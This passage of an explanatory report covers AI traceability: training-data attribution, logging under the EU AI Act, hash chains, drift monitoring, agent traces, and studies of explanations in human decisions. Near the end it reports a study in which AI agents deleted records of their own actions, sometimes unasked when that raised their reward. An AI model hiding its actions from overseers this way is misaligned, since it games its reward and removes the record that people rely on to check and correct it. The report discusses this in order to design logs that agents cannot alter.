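A supplier can also replace a model without telling its customers, so the lender's code calls the same model name but reaches different weights. The lender can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version and storing the version that the supplier's system returns. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026), a study of automated job interviews, lists "gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17" as the model that wrote the test answers. A customer without the weights cannot hash them to verify the supplier's version label, but can send a fixed set of test cases every day and look for a change larger than the usual variation between runs.

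### Influence functions

A lineage graph shows that a record went into training, but not whether it affected the model's behaviour. Training-data attribution tries to measure that effect by looking for the training examples that gave the model its behaviour. The attribution graphs in the previous section instead trace steps inside a finished model.

The direct method is to remove one example, train the model again and compare the outputs. With a million examples, this would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

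influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output to explain. L is the model's loss, and each ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the loss on z′ would rise if the model were trained without z.

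Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same repayment score for everyone, 60, which is the average score of 100 past customers. Its loss on a customer is half the squared error. One past customer has a score of 90, perhaps because of a typing error. The output to explain is the prediction for an applicant whose true score is 50.

- The gradient for the past customer is 60 − 90 = −30.
- The gradient for the applicant is 60 − 50 = 10.
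- H is 1, so the influence is 10 × 1 × (−30) = −300.

Dividing by 100 gives −3, so removing the past customer should lower the loss on the applicant by about 3. When we remove that customer, the average changes to 59.7 and the loss falls from 50 to 47.02, a drop of 2.98.

For a network, H is far too large to compute. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. Software uses approximations instead. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. GradSim leaves H out and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates H from correlations within compressed gradients. K-FAC replaces each layer's part of H with a product of two much smaller tables, each with a million entries for this layer.

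The formula also assumes that training ended at a point where any change to the parameters would increase the loss, but training of large networks usually stops before that. Estimating the effect of removing one example can also miss where an output came from. If 50 documents state the same fact, the model would still learn it without any one of them, so the formula may assign each document almost no influence even though together they are the source.

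### How well attribution finds the source

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the three approximations by training small language models with and without certain material. In one test, they removed sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mention only one. For facts that only the model with the full data had learned, they checked whether the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both halves. At most 35% did. Results for grammar were better but uneven. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a plain word search found every time.

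The low figure for facts only partly reflects error. With K-FAC and a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact. Such sentences can still help a model, for example by making "Warsaw" a more likely answer to any question about capitals. But the top result is usually not a document that states the fact.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only the documents they wrote could be the source. With one document per fact, the TRAK method found about 90% of the sources. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. Word search did well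 throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

Much of the problem was that only a few tokens in a document contain the fact, while the usual score averages over all of them. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token a probability p, the token's gradient includes a factor of 1 − p, so a token the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its weight. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without that factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens. With these changes, the simplest gradient method found 100% of the sources in one setting, up from 1%.

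They also ran the more demanding test of removing the top-ranked documents and retraining, this time on a fact-tracing benchmark that *TRAK* (2023) had used. Accuracy should fall further when the removed documents matter more. Changing the loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. These are large gains, but the experiments covered one-token answers and models fine-tuned on small collections, not the pretraining of a large model.

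Results that depend this much on the method are risky evidence in a dispute, such as one over payment for copyrighted text. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A claimant should therefore have to name the method in advance or report results from several methods.

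### Exact text matching

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds passages of a language model's reply that appear word for word in its training data. The system does not use gradients. For the largest model it covers, the training data contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search is fast because the developers sorted the data in advance. They treat every position in the training text as the start of a string and put all these strings in alphabetical order, as in a dictionary. Finding a phrase then takes repeated halving, about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries, instead of a scan of the whole collection. For each reply, the software

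1. finds the longest matching passage that starts at each position, and drops any that lie inside another match;
2. keeps the passages whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply;
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each passage;
4. merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

The main steps took 4.5 seconds on average for replies of 458 tokens. In one example, a user can click on a claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, read the documents that contain the same wording and judge how reliable they are.

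A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the document caused the output, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The model may have learned the same sentence from many other pages, or composed it from common phrases. A model can also learn a fact from a document and express it in different words, which leaves nothing to match. Exact matching can be fragile for computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables breaks a long match into short, common fragments. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on those longer than 15.

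Showing that training data caused an output requires changing that data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats retraining without the top-ranked examples as the true test of influence, and word overlap as irrelevant. Retraining is too expensive for most outputs of a large model, so exact matching and influence scores mainly help identify documents to examine.

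### Checking quotations

Tracing a model's judgement to a document it was given is much easier than tracing it to training data. A lender or employer can require a language model to quote the passage behind each judgement, and ordinary software can check that the passage appears in the document.

Alsayed tested this on interviews for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. In the final round, a language model assessed 216 answers on three criteria each, for a total of 648 assessments. Each assessment classified the answer as showing competence, showing bad practice or giving too little evidence. The software verified the quotations in 608 assessments, 34 needed no quotation, and six failed the check.

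The check had little effect on the decisions. 9 of the 200 firm recommendations disagreed with the reference judgements without the check, compared with 8 of 195 with it. An earlier round had 26 disagreements either way. These figures are weak evidence about accuracy, because all the answers were synthetic and the same family of models produced both the answers and most of the reference judgements.

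A genuine quotation may not support the model's conclusion. Suppose a candidate says, "I restarted the server and the error went away," and the model quotes this as evidence that the candidate found the cause of a fault. The words are in the transcript, but they describe removing a symptom. Checking quotations against the transcript catches invented evidence, but Alsayed notes that it doesn't show whether the model interpreted real evidence correctly.

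A genuine quotation also does not show what the judgement depended on. A language model could refuse Ana because of her name and then quote the missed payment from her file. The quotation would be accurate and might even justify the refusal, but it would not be the reason for it.

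## Tracking what a system does in operation

An investigator can trace Ana's refusal back to model M12 only if the lender's software recorded which version scored her. Many such records together also show patterns across decisions, such as a rise in the share of refusals since spring.

### Events and log entries

Each entry in a log records an event. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard (prEN 18229-1), defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If the lender's repayment records normally update every night, a missed update is an event worth logging, because the model may then score applicants on old data.

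ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), a draft of international standard 24970, groups the triggers for a log entry by source.

| Source of the trigger | Examples | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | user requests and their outcomes, software errors, unusual inputs | The software scores Ana |
| Automated monitoring | model drift, unwanted bias, inputs outside the intended domain | A monthly check finds more applicants with high debt |
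| Human oversight | manual interventions, audits | A loan officer overrides a refusal |

According to the draft, an entry can include a timestamp, the component or person that generated it, a code for the type of event, the content itself and a level of severity. With made-up reference numbers, the entry for Ana's refusal could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48213 |
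| Time | 2026-09-14T10:32:07Z |
| Source | loan-scoring service |
| Event | automated credit decision |
| Severity | routine |
| Application | A-7731 |
| Input values | income 1, debt 1, missed payment 1 |
| Preprocessing code | P5 |
| Model version | M12, with its hash |
| Score and threshold | 35, 50 |
| Decision | refuse |
| Human involvement | none |
| Previous entry's hash | value copied from entry 48212 |

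The "Z" gives the time zone. Without it, an investigator could put events from two offices in the wrong order. If a loan officer had made the final decision, the log would need another entry with the same application number and the officer's identity and decision.

The entry records the score of 35 but doesn't explain it, for example by showing how much Ana's debt contributed. An analyst can work that out by rerunning M12 on the logged inputs, but not if the log contains only "A-7731, refused". The lender should also keep the explanation it sent to Ana, since a later rerun won't show what she was told.

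### Hash chains

Suppose someone at the lender changes Ana's logged score to hide a mistake. A hash chain can reveal the change, because the software computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

hash_t = H(entry_t, hash_(t−1))

A toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the score in the new entry and keeps the last two digits, starting from a previous hash of 0. The log holds three scores, and someone later changes Ana's from 35 to 55.

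| Entry | Original score | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's colleague | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Ana | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| another applicant | 55 | 30 | 70 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 45 where the log holds 25, and every later hash can differ too. Two-digit hashes often match by accident, but real hashes cover the whole entry and are so long that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same hash.

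However, a person who can rewrite the entire log can also replace 25 and 30 with 45 and 70, which makes the chain consistent again. The lender can make such a change detectable by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside auditor. If the auditor already holds the 30, a chain that now ends in 70 must have changed. Digital signatures also help, as long as the person altering the log cannot use the signing key. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks protection on a scale from none, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures that a third party can verify.

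An intact hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. It also can't reveal an event that the software never logged, because the next entry links to the last one that exists. Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so the deletion is detectable only if someone outside already holds a hash from the deleted part.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

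The AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems, including credit scoring. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that such systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market;
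- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The provider is the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, so it does not list the fields that a credit model's log must contain. Logs for remote biometric identification must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If the police stopped someone because of a false match, an investigator could use these records to examine it. But the minimum doesn't include input data from searches without a match, so the required records could not show an investigator why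 the system missed someone on the watchlist.

Under Article 19 of the AI Act, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. They meet the AI Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

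Six months is short for lending, because an applicant approved on the same day as Ana might default two years later, and the lender would need the old log entry to compare the prediction with the outcome. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so an authority might still be able to read how the system was supposed to work after the logs of what it did are gone.

The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lets authorities demand access to a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. Unlike Article 86, the logging duties are among the provisions whose breach can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The limit is normally the higher figure, but for small firms it is the lower one.

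In July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties, among others, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment's recitals give late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. According to the recitals, the exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells the first copy of a scoring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements.

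### The two logging standards

The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the general method for logging, and prEN 18229-1 connects that method to the Act.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires an organisation to choose which events to log according to risk and to explain its choices in the technical documentation. It does not prescribe one log format for every system. The documentation must also cover how precise the timestamps are, how privacy limits the log and what the system does if the log runs out of space. For example, a lender must decide whether to stop scoring applicants or continue without a record if its log is full. For errors, the draft calls for logging the error code, its severity, any retries and any fallback, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German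 engineering association VDE.

The European draft uses "traceability" more narrowly than people do when they trace a model to its training data. For Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider chooses a level of traceability by answering questions about the harm the system could cause, and the answers determine which extra requirements apply. If the harm could be irreversible, the logs must be kept long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. A wrong refusal that made Ana lose a house she was about to buy might count as irreversible, and keeping the logs for six months could then be far too short.

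Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 had closed in February, and the text had since become a final draft, which is still its status in a European standards repository. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the Serbian standards institute, gives 27 July as the date of the next stage. A standards catalogue gives May 2027 as the expected publication date, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. A company can already design its logs around the drafts, but it will be legally presumed to comply with the Act only if it follows a finished standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal.

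### Monitoring drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the outcome, that can make a model less accurate. To detect changes in the inputs, lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares how a feature is distributed in two periods:

PSI = Σ over groups i of (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

Here p_i is the share of people in group i in the reference period, and q_i is the share now. Suppose the share of applicants with high debt rises from 50% to 70%, so the share without it falls from 50% to 30%. Then

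PSI = 0.2 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.17

A PSI below 0.1 usually counts as no substantial change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and one above 0.25 as a substantial change. The rise in debt therefore counts as small, although it raises the share of refusals from 50% to 60% if the other features stay the same.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports the main objection to these thresholds, which is that they ignore the number of people and groups. Even if nothing has changed, two random samples will differ a little. With n people in one sample and m in the other, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly

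(number of groups − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten income bands and 100 applicants in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, so a lender would often investigate a change that had not happened. With two groups and 10,000 applicants in each period, the chance average is only 0.0002. A rise in high debt from 50% to 55% would then give a PSI of 0.01, about 50 times the chance average, but the lender would record no substantial change. A statistical test can show whether a change is real, but the lender must still decide whether it is large enough to matter.

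Checking features one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. If half of applicants still have high debt and half still have a missed payment, but the same applicants now have both, each feature has a PSI of zero. But the average score falls from 45 to 42.5, because the joint penalty now affects half of applicants instead of a quarter. The lender should monitor the scores as well.

Input monitoring cannot show whether the model has become less accurate. If debt still predicts default as well as before, the extra refusals may be correct. But if a new support scheme helped people with missed payments repay their loans, the model would become too strict even if the applicants were the same as before. The lender has to compare predictions with repayments to discover this, and repayment data may take months or years to collect.

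Feature attributions can help explain an alarm. Each month, the lender calculates Shapley values for all applicants against the same baseline, the original population, which has an average score of 45.

| Measure | Original population | High debt at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| PSI for debt | 0 | 0.17 |
| Share of applicants refused | 50% | 60% |
| Average score | 45 | 42 |
| Average Shapley value for debt | 0 | −3 |
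| Average absolute Shapley value for debt | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Debt's average contribution accounts for the whole three-point fall in the average score. A lender that monitored only the absolute values, as in the usual importance ranking, would see no change in debt's importance. A lender that recalculated the baseline from each month's applicants would also see no change, because the average contribution would then always be zero.

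Monitoring attributions is most useful for models with hundreds of features, since many features can drift without affecting the score. It can also reveal a change to the model itself, which monitoring the inputs cannot. If a supplier raised the penalty for a missed payment from 15 points to 25, every feature's PSI would stay at zero, but the average absolute attribution for a missed payment would rise from 10 to 15. Monitoring attributions can't detect a change in how well people repay, because attributions depend only on the model and its inputs.

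### Traces of AI agents

An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, often using other software as tools. One agent might fetch Ana's repayment record, call the scoring model, draft a refusal letter and send it. To record how these steps fit together, developers use a trace, which is a set of nested records called spans. Each span has its own identifier, a start and end time, and the identifier of the larger step it belongs to.

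| Span | Part of | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Handle application A-7731 | – | the whole task |
| 2. Fetch repayment record | 1 | tool, query and result |
| 3. Score applicant | 1 | model M12, score of 35 |
| 4. Prepare refusal letter | 1 | work handed to a second agent |
| 5. Call language model | 4 | model version, prompt and draft |
| 6. Approve letter | 1 | loan officer, time and approved text |
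| 7. Send letter | 1 | recipient, text and delivery status |

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, provides a common format for spans. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to operations such as running an agent, calling a model and using a tool, so an auditor can use the same software to read traces from different suppliers. These traces may still be incomplete. Recording prompts and tool results is optional because they can contain private data, and a developer may have to add a span for a step such as the loan officer's approval.

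Nian and colleagues found that traces often omit or poorly represent approvals, retries and handoffs between agents. In their example, an agent queries customer records and tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval before sending it. If the trace contains only the query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or bypassed them.

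They also show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the lender requires a loan officer to approve every refusal letter before it goes out. If the trace has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether any letter complied, however many entries there are. The lender should therefore list the rules it wants to check before it designs the log.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that developers mostly build traces to find bugs. As a result, a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not whose request authorised the recipient or whether a policy allowed the message. The person affected often gets no comparable record.

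A trace shows the order of an agent's steps, but not necessarily which information each step relied on. If an agent read a borrower's repayment record and then her name before drafting a letter to her, either could have influenced the wording. The agent's written reasoning may not show which one did, so an auditor would have to change the name and run the agent again to see whether the wording changes.

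### How complete agent traces are

Software can lose records even when nobody tampers with them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions on a system with OpenTelemetry's default settings. In each run of the main test, Theodoro shut down the two programs that relay the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions.

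The agents' own traces gave the right number in none of the 277 runs that Theodoro analysed. Combining the traces with the servers' access logs and the changes left in the final data gave it in only 2. The results show that an ordinary outage can leave gaps that no combination of the surviving records fills. They don't show how often real logs are incomplete, because every run included a deliberate outage.

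Theodoro then estimated how many actions were missing from every record, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the trace and access logs together contain 80 actions, and the final data shows the effects of 60, of which 48 also appear in the logs. The logs therefore contain 80% of those 60 actions. If they also contain 80% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The records contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions, so 8 are missing from all of them.

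The 95% interval for this estimate contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to just under the 90% target set in advance. Without the final data, the interval contained the true number in only 10 runs.

The method assumes that an action is equally likely to be missing from the logs whether or not it left a mark on the final data. In simulations where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no mark, the success rate fell from about 95% to 19%. The intervals barely widened, so an auditor would have no warning that the estimate was wrong.

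A simpler check is to number every action at a single point that all actions pass through, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a missing record. This fails if actions can bypass that point. When 5% of the simulated actions did, the counter's interval almost never contained the true number. For a lender with numbered applications, the easiest test is whether each one has exactly one final decision in the log. This would catch a missing refusal but not a missing tool call.

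### Cost, privacy and security

Logging every credit decision takes little storage. At one kilobyte each, a million entries like Ana's would take up a gigabyte. Agent traces can be much larger, because a language model often receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation has 50,000 tokens, but a trace that stores every prompt in full has 1,275,000. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of this repetition.

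Protecting the records can also add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for software that checked each of an agent's actions before the agent took it and wrote a tamper-evident record. That is negligible for a loan application, though it might matter in a system that acts hundreds of times a second.

The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully predict what they will need to log. Keeping everything is a poor solution, though, because detailed logs can expose customers' data, employees' actions and passwords to people who don't need them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limiting what logs are used for, who can access them and how long they are kept, and providing a way to extract only the evidence that a particular dispute requires. For example, an auditor checking Ana's refusal needs her entry and the model version, but doesn't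 need other applicants' files.

Access to the log also matters for security. Stolen entries can reveal the loan formula, just as detailed explanations can. An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted records of their actions when asked to, and sometimes did so unasked when it raised their reward. A separate component should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

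Hash chains create a further privacy problem, because deleting an applicant's data from the log breaks the chain. The lender can avoid this by keeping personal data in a separate file and putting only its hash in the chain. An ordinary hash would not hide Ana's three feature values, since anyone could hash all eight possible combinations and see which one matched. The software should add a long random number to her data before hashing it and store that number with the data. When the lender deletes both, the chain stays intact and nobody can use it to recover her values.

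## Whether explanations help people decide better

A loan officer reviewing Ana's rejected application may have a complete log entry and a faithful explanation of her score and still make the wrong decision. Measures of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model, so they can't show how people use the explanation. Researchers test this by giving people a task, showing explanations to only some of them, and comparing the results.

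### Four outcomes

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate the explanation or say how far they trust it | The officer likes the explanation |
| Predicting the model | People guess the model's output before seeing it | The officer can guess an applicant's score |
| Appropriate reliance | Researchers count how often people follow right advice and override wrong advice | The officer overrides the model only when it is wrong |
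| Decision quality | Researchers compare the final decision with the right answer | Applicants who would repay get loans |

NIST's principle that explanations be meaningful is closest to predicting the model, because it concerns what the recipients understand.

An explanation that succeeds on one outcome may fail on another. An officer may like an explanation because it sounds sensible, even if it is false. Anyone with the loan formula can predict that Ana will score 35, but the formula doesn't show whether she would repay. People can also rely more on a model without making better decisions. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

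| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| Following all advice | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 + 0 = 80 |

With explanations, the officer follows the model 88 times instead of 72, but the gain on right advice equals the loss on wrong advice. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. An officer who always follows the model gets the most decisions right but never catches its mistakes, so higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

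### Which explanations people prefer

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (2024), Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues asked 42 people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with and without explanations. They compared two global explanations, one local explanation, and anchors.

| Explanation | Scope | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | People who trusted it most |
|---|---|---|---|
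| Words from a logistic regression | global | 3.04 | 27 of 39 |
| Rules from a decision tree | global | 2.96 | 9 of 39 |
| Anchors | group of cases | 2.62 | 1 of 39 |
| Words from LIME | local | 2.55 | 2 of 39 |

People found the global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy, but Cesarini and colleagues concluded that they were less practical, meaning that people answered more slowly with them. People answered faster with rules than with lists of words, and fastest with anchors. Cesarini and colleagues don't report whether the explanations made the answers more accurate.

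Some participants said they trusted an explanation because its words were "really related to the movie". This is another reason for caution, because a global list of words typical of good reviews will sound right for almost any good review, even if the classifier relied on something else in that one. The trust result also comes from a single question per person.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

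Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants had a model with two features and others had one with eight. Some could see the formula and others could not. The predictions were the same in every group, so only the presentation differed. The two-feature formula was

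price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw this formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Both groups would have made better estimates, on average, by accepting the model's figure.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In the other experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before using the model, and the difference disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers displayed a warning that the apartment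 was unusual.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, but they did not measure attention directly. The result also doesn't refute the case for readable models, because looking for faults in a formula is a different task from using it to judge one case after another. The researchers used the visible formula to work out which apartments the model would misprice, much as doctors found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model.

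Short explanations don't help with every task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick out the more accurate model.

### Teams of people and AI

In many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone correctly classified 51.1% of hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive. They reached 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87.0%, so letting it decide without them would have been the most accurate option.

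*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the other groups also saw explanations.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Adding explanations didn't significantly raise accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as in the officer's example above.

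Better explanations led more people to call the AI's help useful, but did not make their decisions more accurate. When a human expert chose the highlighted phrases in the beer reviews, 70% of participants called the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing explanations for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to follow doubtful advice, but they didn't always find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

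### Clinicians and biased models

Professionals might be harder to mislead than online participants, who have little at stake. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of them also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

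| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, which should have made clinicians suspicious. Yet the heatmaps restored only about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, and that difference could have been due to chance. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. They would see a highlighted bone as a warning only if they realised that the model was using it to estimate age.

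Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons' accuracy on 25 brain scans was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the study among the more reliable in its field.

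*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the advice, including a false explanation, will improve their accuracy.

### Trials from 2026

Language models can turn an explanation into a fluent argument, which may make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when given a persuasive or narrative explanation. Much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and the accuracy of their decisions hardly changed. The analysis comparing right and wrong predictions was exploratory, but its result matches what Bansal and colleagues found with simpler explanations.

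Explanations can also leave people with misplaced confidence. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation too. Their confidence rose over these steps, although the explanations did not improve their answers.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw a separate assessment based on each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. People still followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree, and seeing a conflict didn't change their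 decisions. Their mistake is understandable, since agreement between two sources is often evidence that they are right.

Written explanations improved decisions in this experiment by making people follow the AI more, which helps when the AI is right three times out of four. They didn't make people better at spotting its errors.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines many experiments by putting their results on a common scale. The scale here is Hedges' g, which is roughly

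g = (average performance with AI − average performance in the comparison) / standard deviation

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2025) reanalysed 74 older studies, mostly of other kinds of AI, to test whether learning the right answer after each case made a difference.

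| Studies | Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Generative AI | the better of people or AI alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Older, explanations with feedback | the better of people or AI alone | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Older, explanations without feedback | the better of people or AI alone | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

People with generative AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it is only a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways. The same pattern would appear if explanations only made people follow a stronger AI more often.

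Berger and colleagues argue that explanations work when people can learn from feedback how far to trust the AI. The idea is plausible, but the estimate with feedback rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants. Feedback wasn't enough in the study by Bansal and colleagues, who told participants after every review whether they had been right. A loan officer would get much worse feedback than these participants did, because repayment records come late and leave out refused applicants.

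### When an explanation can reveal a mistake

According to Berger and colleagues, Jessica Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that many experiments gave even a perfectly rational participant no way to identify the right answer. Suppose the model is wrong about Ana because the lender recorded her missed payment in error. The officer can then learn which record to check from an explanation that lists the missed payment. But if the record is correct and Ana would have repaid anyway, nothing in a list of her features and their contributions could reveal the model's mistake. An experiment that included only this second kind of mistake would show no benefit from even a perfect explanation.

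This argument may explain many of the null results, but not the most worrying ones. The apartment formula plainly added $350,000 for a third bathroom, and the heatmaps highlighted bones in a search for pneumonia, but most people failed to use these clues.

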